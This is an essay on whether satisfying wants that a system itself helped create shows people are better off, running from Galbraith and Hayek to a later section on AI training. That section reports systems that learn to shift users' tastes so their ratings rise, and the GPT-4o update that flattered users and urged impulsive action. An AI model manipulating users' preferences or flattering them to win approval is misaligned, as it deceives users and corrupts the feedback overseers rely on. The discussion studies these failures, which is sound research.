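The council's defence is that its spending gives residents what they want, and that people are better off when they get what they want. The objection to it can be set out in four steps:

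1. Someone defends a system on the grounds that it satisfies a want.
2. The system helped to cause that want, and people would not otherwise have had it.
3. So without the system, nobody would have had this want and been unable to satisfy it.
4. Satisfying the want therefore doesn't by itself show that people are better off with the system than without it.

The argument applies slightly differently to the resident who stays in every evening, because the town removed a want instead of creating one. Her lack of complaint doesn't show that she lost nothing.

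The words "by itself" in the conclusion matter. A music school creates a wish to hear string quartets and then satisfies it, and its defenders can say that a life with music in it is better. They may well be right, but that is a claim about the value of music, which counting satisfied wants cannot establish. If a system gives people ten new wants and satisfies eight, it adds eight satisfied wants and two unsatisfied ones, but whether people are better off depends on what those wants are worth.

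### Galbraith and Hayek

The best-known version of the objection is in "The Dependence Effect", a chapter of *The Affluent Society* by the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958). He argued that as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies wants increasingly creates them. This can happen passively, when people see what their neighbours have and want it too, or actively, through advertising and salesmanship. In a later edition, he put total advertising spending at about $110 billion in 1987, though he acknowledged that not all of it went on creating wants. He concluded that economists could no longer assume that more production brings more welfare.

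Galbraith accepted that even strange or frivolous wants could be worth satisfying. In his example, if demons attacked a man every morning and filled him with a passion for silk shirts or orange squash, there would be every reason to find him some. But if the man had bred the demons himself, and feeding them made them fiercer, he might wonder whether he should get rid of some demons instead of finding more goods.

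Galbraith also made a stronger claim, that wants can't be urgent unless they are "original with" the person who has them. His evidence was that a hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him he wants food. Friedrich Hayek called the inference a non sequitur in a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). Hayek thought the only innate wants were probably food, shelter and sex. People learn to want everything else by seeing others enjoy it, so if learned wants don't matter, almost nothing civilisation has produced matters either. His own taste for Jane Austen's novels wasn't original with him, and no one could have wanted to read them before she wrote them. Schools even employ writers to give children a taste for literature, and few people value the taste less because it was taught.

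This defeats the claim about urgency, and one of Galbraith's own illustrations also counts against it. He imagined a campaigner who collects money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians need those beds urgently, even though the doctor caused the need. But the doctor can't cite the full beds as proof of how much good he does. The circularity objection therefore doesn't depend on the claim that created wants are unimportant.

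Hayek's second reply was that no single producer can determine what consumers want, because its rivals and many other people are also trying to influence them. Consumers can still choose between the competing offers. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could deliberately determine wants, but he thought they plainly couldn't.

The reply counters the idea that one company controls the consumer, but it is weaker against Galbraith's claim about production as a whole, because car makers can compete for customers while all encouraging people to drive. Hayek added that even if each consumer faced pressure from only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset it. But those people may have seen the same advertisements, in which case their example would reinforce the pressure. Schumpeter and Macpherson had the same worry about political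 parties that shape the opinions they compete to satisfy. A company that controls much of what a person sees, as the owner of a recommender system or chatbot may, comes closer to the case that Hayek conceded.

Hayek also regarded Galbraith's argument as a new excuse for letting political authorities decide how people's money is spent, and pointed out that people who spend unwisely may still have important unmet needs. A government that takes over the spending has to show that it would spend better. The circularity objection doesn't show this, and a government can create wants for its own services too.

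### The fox's reasons

Elster's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, has an adaptive preference. Elster uses the fox to criticize theorists who judge an outcome only by how people rank the options. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox leaves him no worse off, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can't justify keeping them from him.

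Some people have the opposite reaction and want things because they can't have them. Elster calls these preferences counter-adaptive, and they are just as awkward. The usual reason for respecting a preference is to help satisfy it, but someone who wants something only because it is forbidden will stop wanting it once it is allowed.

Elster would like to give weight to autonomous preferences instead, but admits that he can't say exactly what makes a preference autonomous. He offers an analogy and a list. Autonomy is to desires what good judgement is to beliefs: a person with good judgement takes account of a great deal of scattered evidence without giving any of it too much importance. Autonomous desires are those that no irrelevant causal process has shaped, which he calls "a singularly unhelpful explanation". His list of irrelevant processes makes it more definite:

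- adapting to what is possible, or reacting against it
- conforming to other people, or trying to differ from them
- being obsessed with novelty, or resisting it unreasonably

According to Elster, in all of these the source of the change lies outside the person. Hayek's reply is a serious difficulty for this account. Someone who first read Jane Austen because all her friends did acquired the taste by conformity, and so did most people who like their own country's food. If Elster's criterion rules out every influence from other people, hardly any preference will pass. If it rules out only some, he needs a way to tell which ones, and his analogy with judgement doesn't provide it.

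### Markets and motives

Advertisers try to change what people want, but institutions can do so without anyone intending it. In the early 1970s, the economist Herbert Gintis investigated how economic institutions affect preferences, and *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) reviewed the evidence that had accumulated since. Bowles challenged an assumption he traced to Thomas Hobbes, who proposed to think of men as if they had sprung from the earth fully grown, like mushrooms.

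Bowles separates a change in preferences from a change in incentives. A saleswoman who hurries because she earns a bonus for each visit is responding to an incentive, and she may slow down if the bonus ends. Her preferences have changed only if she carries the new attitude into other parts of her life, like the resident who resents waiting even at weekends. Bowles describes several ways markets could cause such a change. They can change how people understand a situation, which leads them to choose differently from the same options. They can replace an interest in the work itself with an interest in the reward. They also affect which kinds of behaviour are rewarded, what people practise at work, and how children learn values.

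One mechanism is dissonance reduction, in which people change their opinions to fit their actions. In an example from the psychologist Leon Festinger, a factory worker becomes a foreman and starts giving orders. This conflicts with many of the views he held as a worker, so he soon adopts those of the other foremen. If the company then surveyed its foremen about discipline, it would partly be measuring the effect of its own promotions. Elster thinks preferences formed this way don't tend to be autonomous.

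Bowles cites a 1965 experimental study in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks and then measured attitudes that had no obvious connection with the tasks. In less than four hours, and without mentioning family or way of life, they changed attitudes ranging from beliefs about how to organise a work group to abstract values about the individual and society. This is strong evidence that what people do can affect what they value, but weaker evidence about lasting preferences, because a change produced in four hours might disappear as quickly. Bowles says that little of the evidence for the effects he describes would convince a confirmed sceptic.

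*Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter, 2005), a later experiment, tried to separate markets' effects on behaviour from their effects on values. People cared less about others when the setting was more anonymous. Competition made them behave more opportunistically, and the market itself also reduced their concern for the other participants. Only this last effect is a change in preferences in Bowles's sense.

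The influence can also run in both directions. *A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* models an economy in which people's attitudes to risk depend on how much market risk they have faced, and their preferences in turn help determine economic outcomes. In such an economy, a poll about how much financial risk people find acceptable would partly measure how much risk they had already faced.

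Bowles thinks deliberate persuasion, such as advertising and political indoctrination, affects what people want, but that other influences appear at least as powerful where researchers have studied them. Nobody deceived the foreman, for example, or tried to change his mind. If Bowles is right, a ban on advertising would leave most of the problem in place.

### Can a democracy take preferences as given?

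Economists often reply that studying where wants come from is somebody else's job. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, quote Milton Friedman, who called this a division of labour with psychologists. That is reasonable for an economist predicting the effects of a tax, but it doesn't help a government that has to decide which preferences to satisfy, especially if its own laws affect them.

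Sunstein (1993) argues in *Endogenous Preferences, Environmental Law* that governments are often in this position. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's result that if bargaining costs nothing, a legal right will end up in the same hands whoever owns it at first. Suppose that a factory would gain 300 from polluting the air in a valley, and clean air is worth 400 to the residents. If the residents own the right to the air, they will keep it, because the factory would pay at most 300. If the factory owns it, the residents will buy it for between 300 and 400, so the air is clean in both cases.

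This assumes that the value of clean air to the residents doesn't depend on the law. Sunstein says it often does, because people tend to value something more once it is theirs. The residents might refuse to sell the right for less than 500 if they owned it, but pay no more than 200 for it if the factory did. The air would then be clean under the first law and dirty under the second, and each result would match people's preferences under that law. The government can't avoid the problem by asking what people would want without any law, because somebody has to own the right before bargaining can start.

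A gap between buying and selling prices doesn't prove that preferences have changed. Residents who could pay only 200 for clean air might value it just as much as those who refuse 500 to give it up, but have less money. To support his argument, Sunstein needs cases where the gap is too large for this difference in wealth to explain.

He drew a political conclusion in *Democracy and Shifting Preferences* (1993). According to a published reply, Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, Sunstein thinks that a democracy may override the preferences people show as consumers in three kinds of cases:

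- when they conflict with people's collective judgements, such as their aspirations for social justice
- when people have adapted to unjust conditions or unduly limited options
- when a series of choices harms the chooser over a lifetime, as with addiction

Ferejohn considers two ways to resist this. One treats people as complete individuals whose preferences exist before society and the state. He argues that even this view needn't oppose every attempt to change preferences, depending on what "preferences" means. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting cigarettes, so a policy that helps him quit frustrates one of his preferences and satisfies another.

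The other view, which Ferejohn calls Burkean, accepts that governments affect what people want but doubts that officials can predict those effects or be trusted to choose well. He treats this as a practical doubt that applies to markets and customs too. Someone who doubts that officials can predict how a broadcasting rule will change people's tastes has no more reason to think that advertisers or television companies can predict the effects of their own decisions. Choosing between intervention and non-intervention requires a theory that can predict the results of each. His argument removes the presumption that leaving things alone is neutral, but it doesn't justify presuming that governments should intervene.

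Another critic thought Sunstein had been too timid. Drawing on the classical republican tradition, Sunstein had argued in *Republicanism and the Preference Problem* (1990) that citizens acting together might improve their own preferences. The political theorist Thomas Pangle replied in his *Comments* (1990) that the ancient republicans also wanted citizens to learn patriotism, religious faith, chastity and deference to elders, none of which Sunstein had discussed. Pangle was concerned with fidelity to the tradition, but his list also suggests a problem for any government allowed to improve people's preferences. It needs an account of which preferences are better, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about policy.

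### When both policies win approval

Suppose residents of the town with no buses have preferences U1 after years of living with roads, but would develop preferences U2 if they lived with good buses instead. The numbers measure how much they value each policy.

| | X: roads | Y: buses |
|---|---|---|
| U1, after years of roads | 6 | 4 |
| U2, after years of buses | 5 | 8 |

If the council keeps spending on roads, residents will go on preferring roads, but if it switches to buses, they will come to prefer buses. A survey taken ten years later would support whichever decision the council had made, so it couldn't show that the decision was right.

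If these numbers come only from people's choices, the council can't conclude that Y is better because 8 is more than 6. The numbers show only the order of the options under each set of preferences, and they have no common scale. Halving both numbers in the second row gives 2.5 and 4, which rank the policies in the same order, but now X appears to win by 6 to 4. To compare satisfaction before and after the change, the council would need some other measure of how well people's lives are going. The same difficulty arises in comparing one person's benefit with another's, though here the comparison is between the same people at different times.

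Counter-adaptive preferences produce the reverse pattern. If residents always want whatever they don't have, they will ask for buses while they have roads and for roads once they have buses, and no decision will win their approval.

Albert and Hahnel argue that a good match between what an economy supplies and what people want may indicate only social stability, because people may have adjusted their wants to the supply. They think a match deserves credit if supply has followed preferences that were developing in the best way. That condition would answer the objection, but it requires a standard for how preferences should develop, and the match can't provide one.

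### Which preferences should decide?

**Initial preferences**, the ones people had before the change, favour roads. This standard stops a system from earning credit for satisfying wants it created. But it would count against teaching a six-year-old to read if she would rather play outside, even if she is grateful for the rest of her life. The standard also depends on an arbitrary starting date. The residents' present preferences come from earlier spending on roads, and Sunstein's argument suggests that law may have influenced preferences at every earlier point.

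Judging a policy by people's **final preferences** has the advantage that they know more about the policy after living with it. But in this town it gives the council no guidance, because people's final preferences will support whichever choice the council makes. It would also justify successful indoctrination, such as a school that teaches girls nothing but housework, if they grow up wanting nothing else.

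**Informed preferences** are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. They work well for the fox in the fable, because one taste would correct his false belief about the grapes. They help less with a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but has stopped caring about sweet things. Similarly, a woman from the housework school might hear an accurate account of an engineer's life and still not want it. The school shaped what she cares about, perhaps without ever lying to her about engineering, and facts alone may not change that. Trying the work for a year might change her preferences as well as inform them.

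Counting only **autonomously formed preferences** would exclude hers, because she adapted to what the school allowed. But Elster's list also excludes some adaptations that seem healthy. After an accident, a climber who can no longer walk may lose interest in mountains and come to love chess. He has adapted to what is possible, yet it would be absurd for his friends to ignore his wish for a chess set. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster distinguished people who deliberately reshape their desires from people whose desires adjust without their noticing. That distinction helps if the climber set out to find a new interest, but he may have drifted into chess. The autonomy requirement also doesn't rule out spiteful preferences, since these can be formed autonomously.

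### What survives Hayek's reply

The reader of Jane Austen, the climber and the woman from the housework school all have wants that something outside them helped to cause. Hayek is right that this alone doesn't discredit any of those wants. The difference between them is how each came about.

This difference allows a narrower objection. A want is poor evidence for a system that would have produced the want whether or not satisfying it did the person any good. The fox would have called any fruit sour if he couldn't reach it, so his opinion is no evidence about the grapes. Nicotine produces a craving in people whose lives it shortens. The school would have made most of its pupils content with housework whatever else they might have been good at. But a teacher who introduces a class to Jane Austen usually fails to interest some of the pupils, and those who go on reading her for years can compare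 her with other writers and stop when they like. Their continued enjoyment is some evidence that the novels are worth reading, even though the teacher created the taste.

The climber also passes this test, provided he could have tried chess and disliked it. Some advertisements pass and others fail. One that tells people about a cheaper train ticket creates a want mainly in those who would benefit from it, while one that links a car with sexual success may work equally well whatever the car is like.

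Nobody can apply the test without making judgements about what is good for people, so it won't suit anyone who hoped to avoid them. Those judgements can be wrong, and Ferejohn's point about prediction applies to whoever makes them. The test also requires information about how a want arose, which sales figures, votes and raters' labels don't contain.

The council could still collect some of this evidence. A free trial of the buses would show whether residents change their minds, but any change could come from a new habit. The council would learn more by also asking people who had moved in either direction between towns with good buses and towns without them. If most people in both groups preferred buses after living with each system, habit alone would be a poor explanation, although people who choose to move may differ from those who stay. If each group came to like what it had, their preferences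 would give the council little reason to choose either policy, and it would have to consider other things, such as cost and how many people can't drive.

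## How AI training can change the preferences it measures

A council that builds roads for decades may change what residents want without meaning to. Training an AI system on people's reactions can go further, by favouring behaviour that gives people tastes that are easier to satisfy. Step 5 of the proxy argument assumes that this doesn't happen or doesn't matter.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. Carroll and colleagues add the person to the things that the actions can change. Her cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she evaluates the system's behaviour, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a in state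 s, both can change:

(s′, θ′) ~ T(· | s, θ, a)

The reward R_θ(s, a, s′) depends on θ, so a person may score the same event differently after θ changes. Someone has to decide which of that person's scores the system should maximise.

### When changing a taste pays better than serving it

Suppose an app compiles a daily news digest for a reader who prefers measured reporting. She scores each measured digest 0.6, for a total of 6.0 over ten days. The app could instead send her alarming digests every day. She scores the first one 0, but it changes her taste, and she scores each of the other nine 1.0. Her scores then total 9.0, so training that maximises the total favours changing her taste. With her original taste, she would have scored those nine digests 0.2 each, or 1.8 in all.

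This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The company's records would show a bad first day followed by nine excellent ones, with no sign that the reader had changed.

Over H days, changing her taste scores H − 1 and serving it scores 0.6H, so changing it scores higher once H is greater than 2.5. Training with a two-day horizon would leave her taste alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person with two possible tastes who can't return to the original one after leaving it. If her long-run average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, every optimal plan over a long enough period changes her taste. The theorem covers only optimal plans, and a real system may never find one, particularly if its training seldom includes long interactions with one person.

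Shortening a system's planning horizon isn't a reliable solution. A clickbait headline gets a click today but loses the reader's trust later, so a system that counts only today's clicks will favour it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon lets a system account for delayed harms, but it also lets the system influence users slowly and be rewarded for it.

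The same numbers could fit an admirable case of influence. A language app might offer a beginner either subtitled pop songs, which she rates 0.6, or a day of grammar, which she rates 0. After the grammar, she finds that she loves reading foreign newspapers and rates them 1.0, though she would have rated them 0.2 before. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story but not the mathematics can reverse people's judgement of the influence, so the scores can't settle whether an influence is legitimate.

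### Eight ways to choose the target

The council could use people's initial or final preferences to judge a policy after the fact. In AI training, the system also maximises the chosen standard, so the choice affects what happens to people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets.

| Target | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It rewards making her easier to please |
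| Final reward | Those she has at the end | It ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | It gives up on helping her to improve on them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if their natural course stays the same | It may permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step at a time | It makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
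| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Final reward restricts influence the least. If the newsreader's new taste also favors alarming stories on the first day, changing her taste scores 1.0 on that day alone, compared with 0.6 for leaving it as it was, so the change raises the score immediately.

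Initial reward can still lead a system to influence people's preferences, although it looks safer because the score ignores any changes to them. If a developer learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, this target favours showing him conspiracy theories. If he later loses interest, the best plan under this target is to draw him back in. The target can also push people away from their starting preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he becomes.

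Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, under which a plan qualifies only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing, under every set of preferences they could come to have. Among the plans that qualify, the developer picks a Pareto efficient one, treating each set of preferences as if it belonged to a different person. This protects the newsreader, but it also blocks the grammar lesson if the beginner, judging by their original taste, would prefer not having the app to reading newspapers.

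Existing systems correspond only loosely to these targets. Training a recommender on clicks resembles optimizing real-time reward, since people click according to their tastes at the time. RLHF for language models partly resembles optimizing final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. It also partly resembles optimizing myopic reward, because raters usually judge one answer at a time. Training over long conversations against a fixed reward model would be closer to optimizing initial reward.

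Collecting fresh labels doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the newsreader's taste has already changed, she will tell the developer that she wants alarming stories, and retraining on her answers will reinforce that taste.

The model shows how training could change preferences, but not how often it does. Three empirical claims are easy to confuse: that training on approval rewards flattery, that models change users' opinions, and that the changed opinions return as training data. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

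### Training on approval and flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

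OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

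A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.7(1 − w) + 0.6w

which is true when w is greater than 0.4. At 0.35 the model still learns to be honest, and at 0.45 it learns to flatter, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

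Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

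OpenAI said in its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

This is good evidence that training on approval can produce flattery that a developer's tests miss. It is weaker evidence about how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a test that removes them one at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites evidence beyond this case. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy throughout models trained with RLHF in a 2023 study, and Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in 2025 that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more sycophantic. Training for a friendly manner can therefore increase flattery even if the developer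 doesn't add users' ratings to the reward.

The GPT-4o case doesn't show that users' preferences changed. People may have liked praise all along. If so, their ratings were always a poor guide to what they valued, which is a failure of step 2. Such approval is no better evidence than the fox's verdict on the grapes, because flattery works about as well on someone with a terrible business plan as on someone with a promising one.

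### Models and users' opinions

Experiments have shown that language models can change what people think. In a 2023 randomised experiment described by Tomašev and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues had people write with the help of a model that favoured one side of an issue, and the writers' own views on policy measurably shifted. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that brief conversations with a model weakened deeply held conspiracy beliefs by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In 2025 Salvi and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters 64.4 per cent of the time when it had basic demographic information about its opponent.

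These results are strong evidence that models can persuade people, but they don't show what models do in ordinary use. Researchers chose which view the writing assistant favored and gave the other models a case to argue. A chatbot trained on approval may instead agree with whoever is using it, which would strengthen the opinions people already have and push different users in different directions. Tomašev and colleagues think sycophancy can create small echo chambers in this way, but this is a prediction that the persuasion experiments didn't test.

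Changing a belief is also different from changing a preference, as in Bernheim's example of Norma and the boxes, although either can change a label. Someone who stops believing that a vaccine is a plot will rate answers about it differently, but may want the same things as before. Carroll and colleagues combine beliefs and preferences in θ, which is convenient for predicting scores but hides this distinction.

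Evidence from social media comes from a longer period and a more natural setting. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people randomly chosen to give up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. This suggests that people's everyday use of a product may be a poor guide to whether it is good for them. However, a feed of friends' posts differs from a chatbot, and giving up Facebook removes much more than its ranking system.

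These experiments show that people's views can change in response to what a model writes, but none shows a system learning to change people's opinions because doing so raised its scores. Carroll and colleagues' theorem describes that kind of learning, and one requirement for it is that a model's writing can change people's views.

### From changed opinions back to training data

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the circularity objection to AI systems, which can help create the wants they satisfy. This affects training only if users' opinions change enough to alter the preference data and the changes last until a developer collects that data.

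OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users to train the next version of the model they were using, so a model could affect its successor's training by changing its users' preferences. In its account, OpenAI doesn't address whether the model had changed those users enough to alter their ratings. The argument that this happens relies mostly on mathematical models.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, study people who use AI to write or polish the posts that others read. They extend a standard account of how opinions spread, in which each person partly follows other people and partly sticks to an original view. Let xᵢ(t) be person i's opinion at time t on a scale from 0 to 1, let Wᵢⱼ be the weight that i gives to person j, and let a be the share of i's opinion that depends on others. If f describes how AI changes an opinion on its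 way to the reader, then in the simplest form

xᵢ(t+1) = a · Σ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t)) + (1 − a) · xᵢ(0)

Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, others' opinions count for 80 per cent, and AI editing moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1, so that f(x) = 0.9x + 0.1. The first posts appear as 0.55, a shift of only 0.05. But readers adjust their views, write slightly stronger posts, and the AI moves those as well. Opinion settles where

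x = 0.8 · (0.9x + 0.1) + 0.2 · 0.5

which gives x ≈ 0.64. The final change is nearly three times as large as the change to the first posts. If f makes no difference to the posts, opinion stays at 0.5.

This influence could also reach raters who never use AI, because they read and talk to people who do. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites recent work in which AI's influence carried over into later conversations between people, affecting their language and what they paid attention to. Recruiting raters who don't use chatbots might therefore avoid only part of the problem.

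Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model the feedback loop itself. Each user has a set of values V and a personal assistant with an estimate M of those values. The user's circumstances favour values E, which change over time. For one user,

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here w is how quickly the user adapts to new circumstances, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly it pulls her towards that estimate. Because the estimate is based on her past behaviour, the assistant pulls her towards the person she used to be. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, she ends up behind them by

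v · (α + λ) / (λw)

With v = 0.002, w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, she lags by 0.04 if the assistant has no influence, by 0.08 if α is 0.1, and by 0.24 if α is 0.5. But the assistant's estimate of her values is off by v/λ, or 0.02, in all three cases. She has no reason to suspect a problem because the assistant still seems to understand her very well. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In their model, people stop using an assistant when it no longer fits them, but with a gap this small and the model's usual settings, she would still use it more than 99 per cent of the time.

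They also simulated 1,000 users with values in 60 dimensions. After a sudden change in circumstances, weakly influenced populations adapted quickly, while strongly influenced ones could remain stuck and keep relying on their assistants. Letting the assistants update faster shortened the delay.

The loop could also slow social change. Suppose outside pressures for change act at a constant speed, but institutions also follow public opinion at the same rate as individuals adapt. Under Tomašev and colleagues' equations, society would change at half the speed of the outside pressures if the assistants had no influence, and at a third of the speed of the outside pressures if α and λ were equal.

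The paper's equations assume that assistants pull people towards their past values. These results show the effects of that assumed influence, but they don't test whether it exists. The paper also warns that distinct cultures could merge into an average that suits none of them, which depends even less on personal assistants. In the basic model, the merging comes from people conforming to their neighbours, and the assistants' influence disappears from the final result.

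This claim therefore has the least support of the three. Other influences could outweigh a model's effect on its users, as Hayek said of advertisers, and raters may judge answers by written criteria that don't change with their opinions. A developer could test the claim with an experiment that none of the studies above ran. It would randomly assign people to use one of two differently trained models for several months, then ask everyone to compare the same pairs of anonymous answers. The loop would be real if each group moved towards the kind of answer its own model tends to give, and reward models trained on the two groups' labels differed in the same direction. Repeating the comparisons a few months later would show how long the effect lasted.

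### Proposals to govern preference change

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually get tired of flattery or suffer from bad advice. But the newsreader was more satisfied in the long run because her taste had changed, so what happened to her would score well on a measure of long-term satisfaction. OpenAI would need information other than satisfaction to detect cases like hers.

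Kanwal and Tran want developers to limit how a system may change people before asking it to make them better off. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments and values, and propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't increase conflict between these layers beyond a set limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** people should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
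- **Bounded influence:** their preferences shouldn't move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system shouldn't make the factual beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when the system is unsure what people want, it should keep their options open.

A change in preferences can meet some of these criteria without being an improvement. Reflective endorsement is judged after the change, when the newsreader will probably approve of her new taste. By the standard of inner coherence, a student who stopped feeling torn between practising the violin and watching television would have made progress, even if she had simply given up on the violin. Epistemic integrity is the most useful check on alarming news, but it applies only if the stories mislead the newsreader. It would count against a digest of true but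 unrepresentative crimes if they made her overestimate the danger, but not against a true and representative digest that just made her enjoy being frightened.

Bounded influence comes closest to protecting her. It compares her expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀. If Δ(t) is the distance between them at time t, the system must satisfy both

Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t, and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

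The second limit, B, applies to the total of the distances from the baseline at every step, so a lasting change keeps counting toward it. If B is 5 and someone's preferences stay 0.1 away from the baseline, she reaches the limit after 50 steps, whether she has come to prefer alarming news or foreign newspapers.

The developer can avoid this result for the language learner by choosing another baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor, who would also have changed the student's tastes. Compared with a good tutor, the language app has hardly changed her tastes. But a developer could excuse the alarming digest in the same way by comparing it with a tabloid newspaper. The constraint gives different results for two cases with the same numbers only because somebody has already decided what kind of influence is normal for each.

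Kanwal and Tran don't specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline, and they don't test the constraints on a trained system. They think the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A calculator app wouldn't need them, but an AI companion that remembers years of conversation might.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a different remedy. They would weaken an assistant's pull whenever its user had fallen behind changing circumstances, and restore it once she had caught up:

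dα/dt = −ηα · ‖V − E‖² + κ(α₀ − α)

Here α₀ is the normal strength of the pull, and η and κ set how quickly it weakens and recovers. In the simulation, this rule let users move away from their old values after a sudden change in circumstances. It worked better when the assistant also updated its estimate of users' values faster, because otherwise the assistant later pulled them back towards their old values. However, the rule requires E, the values that suit the new circumstances. The simulation supplies E, but a real developer would have to estimate it from other signals. Using public opinion would bring back the original problem if assistants had already influenced it.

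### Who decides which changes are good?

To protect people's preferences, a system must decide which changes to prevent, and that decision is a judgement about what people ought to want. Researchers who propose such systems largely accept this objection. Kanwal and Tran say that modelling preference change doesn't settle what AI should be aligned to until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They add that how people would have developed without the system is an inadequate baseline when that development already involves addiction, discrimination or violence. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats every change in social norms as something to adapt to. If society were abandoning protections for human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might benefit them.

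ParetoUD is meant to avoid the judgement by requiring agreement among all possible preferences. But someone still has to decide which preferences count as possible and what the system's inaction would look like. The requirement also gives a veto to preferences that nobody should want to protect, such as an addict's wish to remain addicted. If no option meets this requirement, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all, which they recognise is also a moral question.

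Developers can make fewer value judgements by regulating a model's methods of influence instead of the results. A rule against making false claims or hiding relevant facts applies whether a model is steering someone towards a conspiracy theory or away from one. It doesn't require developers to decide which tastes are better. Such a rule would exclude some of the worst influence but not much flattery, since a model can encourage a reckless plan by dwelling on the plan's real strengths. A rule that also covered selective praise would have to specify how much criticism each plan deserves.

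Another possibility is to let people decide how they want to change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her original request gives the assistant permission to refuse, which is better than a developer deciding what she should eat. But the assistant still has to choose which of her two requests to follow. If it had spent the weeks in between soothing her worries about her health, it would be partly responsible for the second request.

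Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another through changes of mind without a complete theory of which version of a person to side with. A friend who promised to keep Alice away from fast food might make an exception on her birthday but object if she asked every night. However, a friend advises a few people, and Alice can find another one, whereas an AI company applies one policy to millions of users and may profit from some of the changes it permits.

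The GPT-4o case shows why companies will nevertheless have to exercise this kind of judgement. Users in the trial liked the update, but OpenAI later concluded that it should have listened to the testers who had doubts, and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Overriding the users' approval would have served them better here. But a company with that authority could also dismiss complaints by saying that users didn't yet know what was good for them. Alice can agree to limits on how an assistant changes her own habits, but she can't consent for everyone else whose preferences the same model affects.

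## Deliberation, agreed principles and other replacements for raw preferences

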